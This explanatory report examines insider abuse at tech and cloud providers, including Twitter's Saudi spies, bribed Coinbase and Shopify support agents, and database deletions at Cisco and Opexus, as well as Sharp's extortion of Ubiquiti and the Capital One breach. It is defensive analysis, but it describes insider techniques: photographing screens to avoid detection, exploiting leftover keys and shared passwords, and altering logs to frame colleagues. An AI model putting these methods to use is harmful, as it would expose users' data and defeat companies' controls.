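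Not all of Alzabarah's targets were peaceful critics. One of the accounts he opened on 29 May had posted pictures of an improvised explosive device. Saudi Arabia had recently announced a $1.9 million reward for information that would avert terrorist attacks, and in a note on his phone, addressed to Binasaker, Alzabarah wondered whether it "applies to us". He may have told himself that some of this was counter-terrorism, but that would not explain why he looked up @mujtahidd, or why he twice looked up a well-known critic of the royal family who had asylum in Canada.

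The evidence that Alzabarah passed data on is stronger than anything the jury heard about Abouammo's lookups. On 6 June he allegedly accessed four users' accounts between 12:20 and 12:50 p.m. At 5:33 p.m., Binasaker saved a note about the same four users in his own email account. For one of them, it gave a name, an approximate age, an IP address and the time of a login that morning. Twitter had answered an emergency request about that user, but it did so before the login, so its answer could not have been the source. There had been no request about two of the other users.

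The fourth user normally hid his connection with encryption. According to the note, "we" had tracked him and found that he had once signed in without it, 12 days earlier, which exposed an IP address. Twitter had granted an emergency request about this user too, but its standard reply covered only the previous 48 hours of connections, and that sign-in was older. Alzabarah could see much more, including a log of everything a user did on the service, so an employee was useful to Saudi Arabia even when Twitter granted its lawful requests.

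Alzabarah spent personal leave in Saudi Arabia in July and August 2015. He brought his Twitter laptop and allegedly kept accessing users' accounts, sometimes through the network of Almutairi's company. In a note he wrote there in July, he complained that the people he had served had given him no credit, mentioned a problem of his father's that one phone call could solve, and said he wanted "a permanent position" that would secure his family's future. Abouammo received cash, but Alzabarah seems to have wanted a career at home above all.

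### The confrontation and the flight

Twitter confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015. He admitted accessing user accounts without authorisation and said he had done it out of curiosity. The company put him on leave, took his laptop and escorted him out of the building.

Alzabarah left at about 4:29 p.m. and called Almutairi a minute later, but got no answer. That evening, an associate picked him up and drove him near his home while calling Binasaker's phone. Binasaker then called the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles, who spoke to Alzabarah shortly after midnight. At 7 a.m., Alzabarah boarded a plane with his wife and daughter. After a layover of more than six hours in Los Angeles, they flew on to Saudi Arabia. He resigned by email during a flight.

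FBI agents were watching him that evening, and Wu draws on their observations but does not explain why nobody stopped him. Perhaps the agents could not yet justify an arrest, since much of the evidence against him comes from searches of his Apple account and Binasaker's email, which needed a court's approval. Twitter protected its users by cutting off his access at once, but this also gave him a night's warning.

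Within a month Alzabarah had an email address at MiSK, where he allegedly joined a team that monitored and manipulated social media for the Saudi government. Prosecutors announced the charges in November 2019 in the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. They had obtained warrants for Alzabarah and Almutairi and believed both men were in Saudi Arabia. Chen wrote in December 2022 that Alzabarah was working for MiSK.

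### The harm

At Abouammo's sentencing, the sister of a Red Cross aid worker in Saudi Arabia testified that her brother had been seized because of a Twitter account he used to post satire about the government. She said his captors held him in solitary confinement and tortured him with electric shocks and beatings. He went to hospital with life-threatening injuries and has since disappeared.

The Ninth Circuit reports this testimony but does not tie the man's arrest to a particular lookup by either employee. Saudi Arabia could have identified him in some other way, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did. The same uncertainty applies to everyone whose account the two men opened. For example, the holder of @mujtahidd reported on 28 September 2015 that someone had hacked the account, and Twitter agreed that it appeared compromised. Alzabarah had looked it up that day and the day before. Prosecutors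 present these dates together but do not accuse him of the hack.

### A tool left open

Abouammo and Alzabarah could both use Profile Viewer. Twitter gave the tool to media partnerships managers such as Abouammo so that they could check verification requests and complaints about impersonators. Alzabarah did not need it for his work, so Twitter could have removed his access without disrupting its business. His access was probably the "grandfathered" permission that Twitter's security engineer mentioned to the FBI.

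It might not have been enough, however, because Alzabarah, as a site reliability engineer, could reach more user data than Abouammo could. If he did run bulk searches of internal databases on 14 June, he had other ways to get the same information. Blocking an engineer from one tool helps only if the company also blocks him from the databases behind it or monitors his use of them.

Abouammo's case is different because he needed the tool for some accounts. Wu writes that neither man's duties required seeing users' private information, and Abouammo's former supervisor told investigators much the same. Yet Twitter gave managers like him a tool that displayed this information. Most likely, the tool showed more than the work required. A manager deciding whether an account impersonates a minister needs to see its tweets and profile, but seldom its owner's phone number.

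Twitter relied heavily on confidentiality agreements, which both men had signed, and on rules against sharing user data with outsiders. It also kept logs good enough for investigators to later date individual lookups to the minute. The logs would have shown that an engineer with no reason to open accounts opened about eight a minute on 14 June, then used his work laptop in Saudi Arabia while on leave, but Twitter did not confront him until December. Wu says the company has since limited access to user information to staff whose duties require it.

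### Peiter Zatko's disclosures

Peiter Zatko, who led security at Twitter from 2020 to 2022, gave a much more critical account of the company's later controls. In July 2022 he sent a whistleblower complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the FTC and the Justice Department. The Washington Post reported the complaint on 23 August, two weeks after the jury convicted Abouammo. Chen summarised it in the order refusing Abouammo a new trial, which the Ninth Circuit later reviewed.

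Zatko alleged that about half of Twitter's 10,000 employees had access to live production systems and user data. He wrote that every engineer could enter the production environment and that Twitter kept no log of who went in or what they did there. He described insider threats as "virtually unmonitored". He also accused Twitter of tolerating or even assisting foreign governments' efforts to exploit its staff, and of having foreign agents on its payroll. If his account was accurate, Twitter was breaking a 2011 agreement with the FTC that required it to run a programme to protect users' private information.

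Zatko said that Twitter had fired him for raising these problems. Twitter publicly replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and ineffective leadership, and that his account was full of inaccuracies and lacked context. Both had an interest in their version, since Zatko was in dispute with a former employer and Twitter had to answer to regulators. Zatko arrived more than four years after Alzabarah left, so he did not witness the events of 2015 first-hand.

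Zatko's claim about missing logs could be true even though prosecutors at the trial used Twitter's own records of who had opened which account. Those records came mainly from Profile Viewer, while Zatko was writing about the production environment beneath such tools. If his claim is true, Twitter could have traced a media manager who looked up a dissident's phone number in Profile Viewer, but not an engineer who read the same number directly from the database.

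## How have criminals bought access from support staff and contractors?

Criminals have mostly bought access from support agents, often ones who worked for an outside contractor. In the largest known case, at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the agents had no access to customers' money or passwords, but the information they could see was enough to expose 69,461 people and cost the company more than $300 million.

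### Coinbase and its contractor

On 11 May 2025 Coinbase received an email from someone who claimed to have customers' details and internal documents and demanded money for not publishing them. In a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission four days later, Coinbase (2025) stated that the sender appeared to have paid "multiple contractors or employees" in support roles outside the United States to collect the data. In the previous months, Coinbase had detected such workers opening records without a business need and had dismissed them. It concluded that these incidents were part of a single campaign only after it received the email.

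The filing does not name the agents' employer. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) traced part of the scheme to TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing company that had supplied Coinbase with support staff since 2017. In January 2025 TaskUs laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase at its centre in Indore, India. TaskUs maintains that only two of its employees stole data, and that the criminals also recruited at other companies serving Coinbase. The company later alleged, without giving details, that some Coinbase employees were involved.

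The agents could see a customer's name, address, phone number, email address and date of birth, along with images of identity documents, the account balance and past transactions. They could see only masked bank account numbers and the last four digits of Social Security numbers, and they could not access the private keys that control cryptocurrency. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* explained to customers that criminals want such information because it makes them sound credible when they pose as the company and urge someone to move funds.

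The most detailed account of how the data got out comes from customers who are suing TaskUs. Their lawyers probably chose the contractor partly because Coinbase has tried to move claims against itself into private arbitration. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) reports their allegations that an employee in Indore began stealing records in September 2024 and, with an accomplice, recruited colleagues. A former TaskUs employee told the plaintiffs that even team leaders and operations managers took part. The buyers allegedly paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account, and the employee took as many as 200 on some days. Her phone held data on more than 10,000 customers when TaskUs discovered the theft. TaskUs calls the allegations "entirely without merit".

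If the agents did use their phones, the method was crude but hard to detect. Photographing a screen doesn't send a file out of the company's network, and the provider's logs record only that an agent opened an account, which is a routine part of the job.

The plaintiffs' figures are hard to reconcile. Their estimate of the bribes is at least $500,000, according to Digital Money Box's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named*, but at $200 a customer, the data on that one phone would have cost $2 million. Perhaps one photograph often covered several customers, or the buyers did not pay the full rate for all of them, or the estimate is far too low.

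The dates are disputed too. LexisNexis reports that Coinbase told Maine's attorney general the breach occurred in December 2024, three months after the plaintiffs say it began. The technology writer Molly White reproduced a post by someone who claimed that several insiders had sold access over a long period. As evidence, that person shared an image of part of one customer's account, with dates from 7 to 10 February 2025. If the image is genuine, someone was still supplying data after the layoffs in Indore, where TaskUs had removed its whole Coinbase team.

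The extortionists demanded $20 million in bitcoin. Coinbase refused, and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. It first estimated that the incident would cost between $180 million and $400 million. In 2025 it paid $311.2 million in cash for voluntary customer reimbursements and direct legal costs, according to the annual report reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). In August 2025, a panel of federal judges sent customers' lawsuits from four districts to one judge in New York (Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, *Transfer Order*). Litigation was continuing when Coinbase filed its annual report in February 2026.

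Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced on 26 December 2025 that police in Hyderabad had arrested a former customer service agent. "Another one down and more still to come," he wrote (quoted in Cluley, *Coinbase insider who sold customer data to criminals arrested in India*, 2026). No conviction of an agent appears to be public. A Brooklyn man, Ronald Spektor, pleaded guilty in September 2026 to stealing nearly $16 million from about 100 Coinbase users by posing as a company representative, and a judge sentenced him to between four and 12 years in prison. The buyers of the Coinbase data used it for the same kind of impersonation. But the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office's *Brooklyn Man Sentenced to up to 12 Years in Prison* (2026) describes Spektor's case as phishing, so it is not a conviction for buying access.

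### Shopify, Amazon and CrowdStrike

Shopify, which hosts online shops, disclosed a similar but smaller case in 2020. It said "two rogue members of our support team" had schemed to obtain the transaction records of fewer than 200 merchants. Shopify also said in *What happened in the recent data incident* that it had no evidence of anyone using the data.

In a February 2021 indictment, US prosecutors charged Tassilo Heinrich, a Californian who was about 18 at the time of the alleged scheme, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. He allegedly used the stolen records to set up fake shop pages that took business from real merchants, or sold the records to others who defrauded the merchants and their customers. Business Insider reports that the scheme lasted at least a year and that Heinrich allegedly paid a support agent thousands of dollars in cryptocurrency. In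 return, the agent took screenshots or uploaded data to Google Drive, according to a report carried by DP Tribune. These accounts date from 2021, before any trial.

The two workers worked for an outside support contractor, one in Portugal and the other in the Philippines, and had permission to use Shopify's internal network, Digital Guardian notes. Prosecutors did not indict the worker in the Philippines along with Heinrich, according to Flashpoint's *COURT DOC* (2021).

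US prosecutors charged six consultants over a scheme to bribe Amazon employees and contractors on behalf of merchants who sell through its marketplace. Courts have sentenced all five US-based defendants, including Hadis Nuhanovic, who received 20 months in prison. The sixth, in India, was still a fugitive when the IRS published *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced*.

Merchants could buy these services through a middleman. A consultant named Kadimisetty put sellers and other consultants in touch with employees in India, assigned the tasks and negotiated the bribes. In a plea agreement described by the IRS, he admitted responsibility for $100,000 in bribes. Besides providing information, bribed Amazon insiders reinstated banned products and removed bad reviews, according to the Justice Department.

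In November 2025, it emerged that the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike had dismissed an employee for sharing screenshots of its internal systems with outsiders. This is a less certain example of bought access, because the dismissal establishes that he leaked the images but not that anyone paid him. The case also shows that security companies are as vulnerable as others to employees copying what they are allowed to see.

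### Why the trade pays

TaskUs workers in India earned between $500 and $700 a month, a person familiar with their wages told Weiss and Roberts. Molly White cites a lower figure, under $5,000 a year. On either figure, the alleged price of one photograph, $200, was more than a quarter of a month's pay. A day of 200 photographs would have brought in $40,000, or at least four years' wages. Armstrong has said that criminals offered agents much larger bribes, of about $250,000. He was describing offers, however, and two payments of that size would reach the plaintiffs' minimum estimate for the whole scheme.

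Even these prices were low compared with what the buyers could steal. The $311.2 million that Coinbase paid out is about 600 times the plaintiffs' minimum estimate of the bribes. Some of it went on legal costs, so it overstates what the criminals took, but they still took far more than the estimated bribes. Spektor's victims lost about $160,000 each on average. One such successful call would pay for about 800 photographs at the alleged rate, so a buyer could profit even if nearly every customer hung up.

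The agent and the buyer thus value the same record very differently, because the agent compares the bribe with a local wage and the buyer compares it with the savings of a cryptocurrency investor, usually in a richer country. According to Cluley, critics of Coinbase have argued that outsourcing support to poorly paid workers made bribery easier. Sergio Garcia, who runs a company that investigates cryptocurrency crime, made the same point to Weiss and Roberts.

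They are probably right, but even double an agent's salary would not come near $40,000 for a day's work. Better wages might reduce the number who accept, but a buyer does not need many. Armstrong's explanation was that someone who makes the offer to 1,000 people will find "one or two bad apples". Staff at a technology company's headquarters can be bought too. Saudi Arabia paid $300,000 to a Twitter manager in San Francisco.

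Outsourcing also splits the evidence of abuse between two companies, so each relies on the other to share what it knows. Coinbase ran the systems and could see which accounts an agent had viewed. TaskUs hired and supervised the agents and was in a position to notice a phone pointed at a screen. TaskUs says it reported the thefts to Coinbase immediately and handed over all its evidence. The plaintiffs accuse it of concealment, partly because in February 2025 it dismissed the human resources team it had assembled to investigate. Coinbase has since stopped working with TaskUs and announced a new support centre in the United States.

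A person who claimed to be one of the hackers told Weiss and Roberts that his team bribed the agents and gathered the data, then passed it to groups who were better at deceiving customers, and that they all shared the proceeds. He said his team belonged to "the Comm", a loose network of English-speaking teenagers and people in their twenties. Two security researchers found him credible, though nobody has publicly confirmed who he is. If his account is right, an agent's narrow access was useful even to people who could not have exploited it themselves.

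Even narrow access can expose many customers when agents use it repeatedly. An agent who photographed 200 accounts a day, the alleged peak in Indore, would need about 350 days to cover all 69,461 customers. Ten agents working at that pace could do it in five weeks. Because no single lookup would seem unusual, limiting how many accounts an agent can open matters as much as limiting what each account displays.

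### Are support agents easier to buy than engineers?

An engineer's access would be worth far more to a buyer. Twitter's Ali Alzabarah allegedly opened more than 25 times as many accounts in a single day as the TaskUs employee is said to have photographed on her busiest days. Engineers with access to production systems can also copy data in bulk instead of photographing it screen by screen.

These cases suggest that support agents are easier and cheaper to bribe than engineers. The criminals who targeted Coinbase and Shopify bought access from support agents, who are more numerous than engineers and generally earn less. A buyer can also approach hundreds of them with the same message. Among the engineers, Alzabarah comes closest to a paid insider, but the charges against him have not been tried, and he seems to have hoped for a career in Saudi Arabia rather than payments such as $200 a picture.

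Engineers may also take bribes without being discovered. Sales by support agents tend to come to light because the buyers use the data to phone customers, some of whom complain. If an engineer sold a copy of a database to a more patient buyer, there might be no such complaints, and a company that kept poor logs of its production systems might have little other evidence of the sale. The Amazon case does not settle whether engineers took bribes, because the bribed workers' roles are not clear enough. They included employees as well as contractors, and some supplied confidential information about the company's algorithms.

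## How have current and former staff destroyed or ransomed hosted systems?

Engineers who administer a provider's systems can delete them or lock other people out, whereas support agents can usually only read records. In three well-documented cases, one person with an administrator's access did serious damage. A former Cisco employee deleted 456 virtual machines in 2018. In 2025, a man deleted about 96 databases at Opexus, a contractor that hosts data for the US government, just after the company dismissed him. A jury later convicted his twin brother of conspiracy. A cloud administrator at Ubiquiti, a maker of networking equipment, stole company files in 2020 and then tried to sell them back.

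### Cisco, 2018

Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh resigned from Cisco in about April 2018. On 24 September he accessed Cisco systems hosted on AWS and used his own Google Cloud account to deploy code to them. The code deleted 456 virtual machines belonging to Webex Teams, Cisco's service for video meetings, messaging and file sharing. He admitted this in a plea agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Pleads Guilty To Damaging Cisco's Network* (2020).

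More than 16,000 Webex Teams accounts stopped working, some for as long as two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs, or about $3,000 for each deleted machine, and refunded more than $1 million to customers. A company can replace a virtual machine within minutes if it has an up-to-date template and the data is safe elsewhere, so a two-week outage suggests that some of these machines were hard to rebuild. Prosecutors said no customer data was compromised.

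It is unclear whether Ramesh meant to destroy anything. He pleaded guilty to intentionally entering the system and recklessly causing damage, which is a lesser offence than causing damage on purpose, and admitted that he had consciously ignored a substantial risk of harming Cisco. He may have run the code for another reason without caring what it might break, or he may have intended the damage and prosecutors doubted they could prove it. Prosecutors gave no motive when he pleaded guilty, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco's Network* gives none either.

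They also did not explain how Ramesh could still get into Cisco's AWS account five months after he had left. The only technical clue is the Google Cloud account. Code running on Google's machines can control a customer's AWS account only if it presents a credential that AWS accepts. Programs usually use an access key, a secret string that works without anyone logging in, so the most likely explanation is a key that Cisco had not cancelled. But Ramesh might instead have known a password that several colleagues shared, or used an automated system that still gave him access. In any of these cases, AWS would have had little reason to refuse his commands, because it treats a command with a valid credential as the customer's own.

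### What a company has to switch off when someone leaves

Offboarding, the removal of a departing worker's accounts, keys and devices, is harder for engineers than for most staff because their access covers many systems. Personal accounts are the easiest part. Most companies keep a central directory of staff, and disabling someone there locks them out of every service that checks the directory at login. But some databases, code repositories and older servers keep their own user lists, and an administrator has to remove the person from each one separately.

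Shared secrets, such as a database administrator password that several people know, take more work. When someone who knows the password leaves, the company has to change it, update every program that uses it, and tell the colleagues who still need it. Any program the company misses stops working, so teams tend to put off the change, and the old password may keep working for years.

An access key can still work after a company closes a former worker's login, because the big cloud services treat passwords and keys as separate credentials and removing the password does not cancel the keys. Engineers also copy keys into scripts and configuration files and onto laptops. Some keys belong to a service instead of a person, so a search under the former worker's name will not find them. To cancel them all, a company needs a list of every key, who has held it and when someone last used it.

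When a company disables an account, it can easily overlook sessions that are still open. Many services issue a temporary pass at login and accept it until it expires, without checking the account again. Someone already logged in may therefore stay connected for hours unless an administrator also ends the session.

Scheduled jobs and the systems that install new software run under their own identities and keep running after their author leaves. A former worker who can still change the code they run can act through them. Some people also plant harmful code before they leave. A "kill switch" stays dormant until an event triggers it, such as the closing of its author's account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes an employee whose code cost a US company hundreds of thousands of dollars. Cutting off access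 quickly doesn't stop code that is already in place, so someone has to review what the departing worker wrote and scheduled.

When someone resigns, a company usually has a notice period in which to remove their access. A dismissed employee can have a grievance within seconds, so their access has to end no later than the moment they are told. Cisco had the easier task, since Ramesh resigned and is not known to have done anything harmful for five months. Any live session would almost certainly have expired by then, and most companies close personal accounts first. If Cisco closed his, it probably failed to deal with access keys, shared secrets or automation.

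### Opexus, 2025

Opexus, based in Washington, supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies. Some agencies run the software on their own servers, while Opexus hosts the data of others on machines in Ashburn, Virginia. Its two main products are eCASE, for audits and investigations, and FOIAXpress, for public requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Opexus hired Muneeb Akhter as an engineer in October 2023 and his twin brother Sohaib in March 2024.

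Both had been to prison for computer crimes, some of which they committed through earlier jobs. As a contractor at the State Department, Sohaib had opened records on dozens of colleagues and acquaintances, and on a federal agent who was investigating him. He later tried to hide a device behind a wall in a State Department building to reach its systems from outside, but broke it while installing it. Muneeb had hacked the database of a company he was contracting for and stolen customers' card details from a cosmetics company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Twin Brothers Sentenced for Wire Fraud* reports that he also lied about his hacking on a government background form while getting a job with a defence contractor. In October 2015 a judge sentenced Muneeb to 39 months and Sohaib to 24.

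Opexus told CyberScoop that it missed all this because its background checks went back only seven years (*Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*). Muneeb started there almost exactly eight years after his sentencing, so his conviction fell outside that period. But he was probably still in prison when the period began, in October 2016, and a check of his work history should have found a gap. A web search for either brother's name would also have turned up press reports of the crimes. Opexus maintained that its checks met government and industry standards but acknowledged that it should have done more. It has since extended them to ten years. A ten-year check would have caught both brothers when they were hired, but it would miss the same convictions in someone who applied now.

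Opexus wanted Sohaib to work with the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, but the FDIC insisted on vetting him first. This customer's check did find the convictions, and the FDIC warned Opexus's security chief about both brothers, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg News investigation. Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus had hired him on the understanding that he would get security clearances, then moved him from task to task when he did not. If so, the company knew his vetting was incomplete and let him work on government systems anyway.

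Sohaib had already misused that access. On 1 February 2025, at Muneeb's request, he looked up the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles workplace discrimination. Someone then used the password to open that person's email. In May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of trafficking in the password, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. Services normally store passwords only in a scrambled form that staff cannot unscramble. Sohaib got a usable password by querying the database, which suggests that Opexus had not protected the passwords in the EEOC's complaints portal in this way.

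Opexus dismissed both men on 18 February, in an online meeting with its human resources staff. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleges that the company disabled Sohaib's Windows account and cut his connection to its network at about 4:50 p.m. He tried to get back in at 4:55 and failed. Muneeb connected at about the same time and told his brother that he still had access. The indictment alleges that at 4:56 Muneeb blocked other users from an agency's database and then deleted it. Within the next hour, Sohaib remarked that the authorities would "probably raid this place". By 5:52 Muneeb had allegedly deleted about 96 databases. Many held FOIA records, and some held agencies' sensitive investigative files.

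Disabling a personal account is the easiest step in removing someone's access, yet Opexus did it for only one of the two brothers. Nobody has explained publicly why. Muneeb's remark that he was "still connected" may mean that he already had a live session, which someone would have had to end as well as disabling his account. Each minute of delay let him delete nearly two more databases. Opexus admitted to CyberScoop that it had mishandled the dismissals, and said it had retrained its human resources staff.

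Shared login credentials may have been a second weakness. On the day of the dismissals, Sohaib emailed dozens of federal employees to warn them that Opexus gave uncleared staff access to their data and that everyone opened its databases with the same username and password. He was not a neutral witness, but the FBI looked into the claim. Even if he was right, he could not use the password after 4:50 because he had no connection to the network. That is a good reason to cut network access before changing shared passwords.

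Even if Opexus had closed Muneeb's account, he would still have had his work laptop. At 6:22 p.m., an hour and a half after his dismissal, he allegedly copied 1,805 EEOC files from the laptop to a USB drive. To prevent that, Opexus would have had to lock the laptop remotely, block its USB ports or collect it before dismissing him. Prosecutors say that three days later an accomplice wiped both brothers' laptops by reinstalling the operating system.

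Opexus assured customers that it had no evidence of the brothers taking sensitive customer information, even though Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm that investigated the incident, had found the copied files. An analysis by one of the affected agencies criticised Opexus for the contradiction. But it exaggerated the brothers' sophistication when it compared their tactics with those of nation states, since Muneeb had to ask an AI tool how to clear the servers' logs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

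Mandiant found that somewhat more than 30 databases had been deleted, while prosecutors counted 96. Mandiant began work within a week of the deletions and had only the evidence Opexus could give it, whereas federal investigators later seized the brothers' own devices. The Justice Department repeated its figure after the trial, so 96 is probably closer to the truth. Mandiant placed the deletions during the call with human resources, and prosecutors placed them after the dismissal. Both would be right if the call went on for a while after the brothers learned they were dismissed.

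The brothers denied wrongdoing when Bloomberg interviewed them in 2025. On 15 April 2026, Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. The jury that convicted Sohaib over the password also found him guilty of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and of illegally possessing a firearm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but doesn't specify which brother it is for. Prosecutors also charged Muneeb with stealing tax records, including details of at least 450 people. He did not plead guilty to that charge, so it remains an allegation.

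### Ubiquiti, 2020–21

Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer paid close to $250,000 a year, had worked at Ubiquiti since August 2018 and administered its AWS account. In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, he used his administrative access to download gigabytes of the company's confidential data. Offboarding could not have stopped him, because he still worked there. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, he covered his tracks by changing how long the company kept its logs and renaming the files that recorded his sessions to make colleagues appear responsible.

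The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* identifies the employer, which prosecutors call only "Company-1", as Ubiquiti. The company discovered the theft, told its customers on 11 January 2021, and put Sharp on the team responding to it. That month he sent Ubiquiti an anonymous ransom note, posing as an outside hacker. He demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, and promised in return to give back the data and reveal a "backdoor" into the company's systems. Three minutes before the deadline, an employee received a last message, "No BTC. No talk. We done here," as quoted in The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case*. Ubiquiti refused to pay, and Sharp published some of the files.

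After a break-in, companies usually replace any keys and passwords the intruder might have. This would have done little good at Ubiquiti if Sharp, who was on the response team, received the new ones. He was also well placed to learn what his colleagues suspected. Until a company knows whether the attacker is an insider, it has good reason to keep the affected system's administrators off the investigation, though they often know the system best.

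Sharp had hidden his home internet address behind a virtual private network, a service that routes traffic through its own machines. When his home connection failed briefly during the theft, his real address appeared in the records. Investigators also found that he had paid for the service through his own PayPal account. FBI agents searched his house in Portland, Oregon, on 24 March 2021. He denied being the culprit and suggested that someone else must have used the PayPal account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*.

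A few days later he posed to the press as a whistleblower who had worked on the response, and claimed that an unknown hacker had gained full control of Ubiquiti's AWS accounts. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity ran the story on 30 March, and larger outlets then covered it too. Ubiquiti's shares fell by about 20 per cent in two days, which took more than $4 billion off its market value.

In the headline of its announcement, the Justice Department blamed the articles for the whole loss, but in the text it claimed only that the loss followed them. The wording in the text is safer because investors were reacting both to a false story about an outside hacker and to a real theft by someone with administrative access to Ubiquiti's cloud. Ubiquiti confirmed the extortion attempt soon afterwards and hinted that the culprit had inside knowledge of its systems.

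Sharp left the company around 1 April, a week after the FBI's search. Prosecutors do not say whether he could still access its systems during that week. A company can cut off a suspect's access without dismissing him, as Twitter did with Ali Alzabarah.

In February 2023 he pleaded guilty to three of the four counts: intentionally damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data* does not mention the fourth, sending an interstate threat. Before sentencing he argued that the theft had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill" that made the network safer, though his attempt to frame colleagues counts against this. Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) reported that the judge did not believe him.

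Ubiquiti did not divide administrative powers, so one administrator, Sharp, could both take the data and alter the records of who had taken it. If the company had sent copies of its logs to a separate account that he did not control, he could still have stolen the files, but disguising the theft would have been much harder.

### What backups can undo

Backups and deletion delays can both limit the harm from deletion. A backup is a separate copy that the company makes at intervals. With a deletion delay, the system hides a deleted item for days or weeks before erasing it, so an administrator can restore it. The delay has the advantage of restoring the data as it was at the moment of deletion, while a backup restores it only as of the last copy.

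An administrator with full control of a cloud account can often erase its backups or shorten the deletion delay, much as Sharp changed the settings for Ubiquiti's logs. The backups therefore need to be in another account with different administrators, or have a minimum retention period that nobody can reduce. Requiring a second person to approve large deletions would also protect them.

The frequency of a company's backups determines how much data it loses, and its customers must wait while it restores the rest. Cisco's problem seems to have been slow restoration, while Opexus had both problems. The deletions took eCASE and FOIAXpress offline, and Opexus's own review found that some data was permanently lost. Claims Journal reported that several agencies told people that FOIA requests filed in the four days from 14 February were "lost". One would expect this gap if the last usable backup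 dated from 14 February, the Friday before a public holiday. Restoring that backup would have recovered older requests, but not those that arrived over the long weekend or on the Tuesday of the dismissals.

The Export-Import Bank, a government lender to exporters, had a longer disruption, affecting every request submitted between 18 February and 18 March. The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info* describes those requests as lost, but according to Bloomberg the bank said only that the outage had affected them. The system seems to have stayed down, or worked badly, until someone rebuilt it, since no backup could explain a gap that began on the day of the deletions and lasted a month.

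Opexus told CyberScoop that it had helped its customers restore data, but did not say how much. A year after the deletions, Senator Bill Cassidy was still asking the company whether it had recovered the databases, in a letter from the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee (2026). People can refile a lost FOIA request if they are told it is gone, but an investigator's case file may be impossible to replace. Opexus has not said publicly whether it lost any case files.

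A deletion delay would probably have spared the agencies most of this. A delay is easier to arrange on a large public cloud, where it is often a setting. On servers that a company runs itself, an ordinary command to delete a database may remove its files at once, so the company has to build the delay into its storage.

Neither arrangement protects against copying. Ubiquiti never lost its data, so even perfect backups would not have helped against Sharp's threat to publish it. At Opexus, the stolen copies did harm for longer than the deletions. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Muneeb Akhter took about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network and used them to get into hundreds of people's email accounts. He was allegedly still trying them in December 2025, almost ten months after his dismissal, when he booked a flight with a stranger's air miles.

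## Was the 2019 Capital One breach an insider abuse?

The breach was probably not an insider abuse, although lists of insider incidents often include it. In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, copied the personal information of about 98 million Americans from storage that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. A jury convicted her of wire fraud and computer crimes in June 2022. The case resembles the one at Cisco because she had once worked for the provider that held the data. But Ramesh seems to have used access that outlasted his job, while the charges against Thompson include no allegation that she used access left over from her job at AWS.

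### The job and the breach

Thompson was a systems engineer on S3, AWS's storage service, according to the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025). In *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, FBI agent Martini (2019) reported that Thompson's online résumé dated the job to 2015–16. Amazon confirmed that she had worked there until 2016, according to Business Insider's *Amazon's cloud was at the heart of the big Capital One hack*. The earliest intrusion listed in the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment was against a data-protection company on 5 March 2019. Thompson had therefore left Amazon at least two years and two months earlier, and perhaps more than three years earlier.

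Capital One's logs show a first attempt to reach its data on 12 March. On 22 March Thompson copied files that included credit card applications, and on 21 April she accessed the bank's storage again to list its contents. The FBI arrested her in late July, after an outsider tipped off the bank.

Two facts suggest that Paige Thompson no longer had any access from her old job at AWS. She scanned millions of internet addresses associated with AWS to find customers with weak defences, which an engineer with a working route into S3 would not have needed to do. She also got in with temporary credentials that customers' own machines issued in 2019. AWS replaces such credentials frequently, so she could not have kept them since leaving in 2016. The fact that she hid her location proves little, because Nickolas Sharp hid his while still employed at Ubiquiti.

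The wording of the charges does not settle whether the breach was insider abuse. Prosecutors accused her of access "without authorization", but that phrase could also describe a former employee's use of a forgotten key.

### How she got in

Capital One had misconfigured one of its web application firewalls, programs that inspect incoming requests to a website and block suspicious ones. The error let commands from the internet reach a server that the bank rented from AWS, and the server carried them out. Thompson's scanning program looked for servers with this fault.

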